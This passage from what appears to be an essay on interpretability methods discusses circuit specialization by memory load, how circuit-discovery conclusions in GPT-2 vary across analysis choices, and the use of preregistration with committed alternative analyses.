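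The evidence against specialization is incomplete. The connections helped their own group slightly more, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage almost disappeared with zero ablation, but zero ablation also reduced the larger models to near chance, which left little room for a difference. Still, the method transfers well to load. Researchers could run the low-load circuit on high-load items and the high-load circuit on low-load items, then test whether the connections found only at high load help more on high-load items. They would need to compare the gains on a suitable scale, because low-load scores may already be near their ceiling.

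### Fixing the analysis in advance

Results also depend on the choice of method. *Explanation Multiplicity* covers 15,840 combinations of method choices for one task in GPT-2, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. Conclusions changed in 73% of comparisons, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The most common conclusion (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour comes from a widely spread circuit mainly in the early layers. The second most common (28.5%) was that it comes from a small circuit mainly in the late layers.

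The choice of score mattered most, but using one score throughout still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. Drawing a different sample of prompts mattered far less, so collecting more items would not have resolved most of the disagreement. The study covers only one model and one task. Much of the variation came from differences in circuit size, which a study of a few chosen heads can keep constant.

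Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing among such analyses after seeing the results. They publish the plan before running the main experiment and record any later changes. *Explanation Multiplicity* was preregistered and also had two abstracts written in advance, one for each possible outcome. For a load study, the plan should name the components or the rule for selecting them, the load levels, the number of passages, the filler for ablation, the score, the controls and any equivalence margin.

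A preregistered analysis can still depend on an arbitrary choice, such as using mean rather than resampled activations as the filler. The plan can therefore include a few alternative analyses that the researchers commit to reporting whatever the results. If the interaction is positive with both fillers and in both log-odds and log-probability, readers have less reason to suspect that it depends on one particular choice. If its sign varies across these analyses, testing more items will make each estimate more precise but won't resolve the disagreement.
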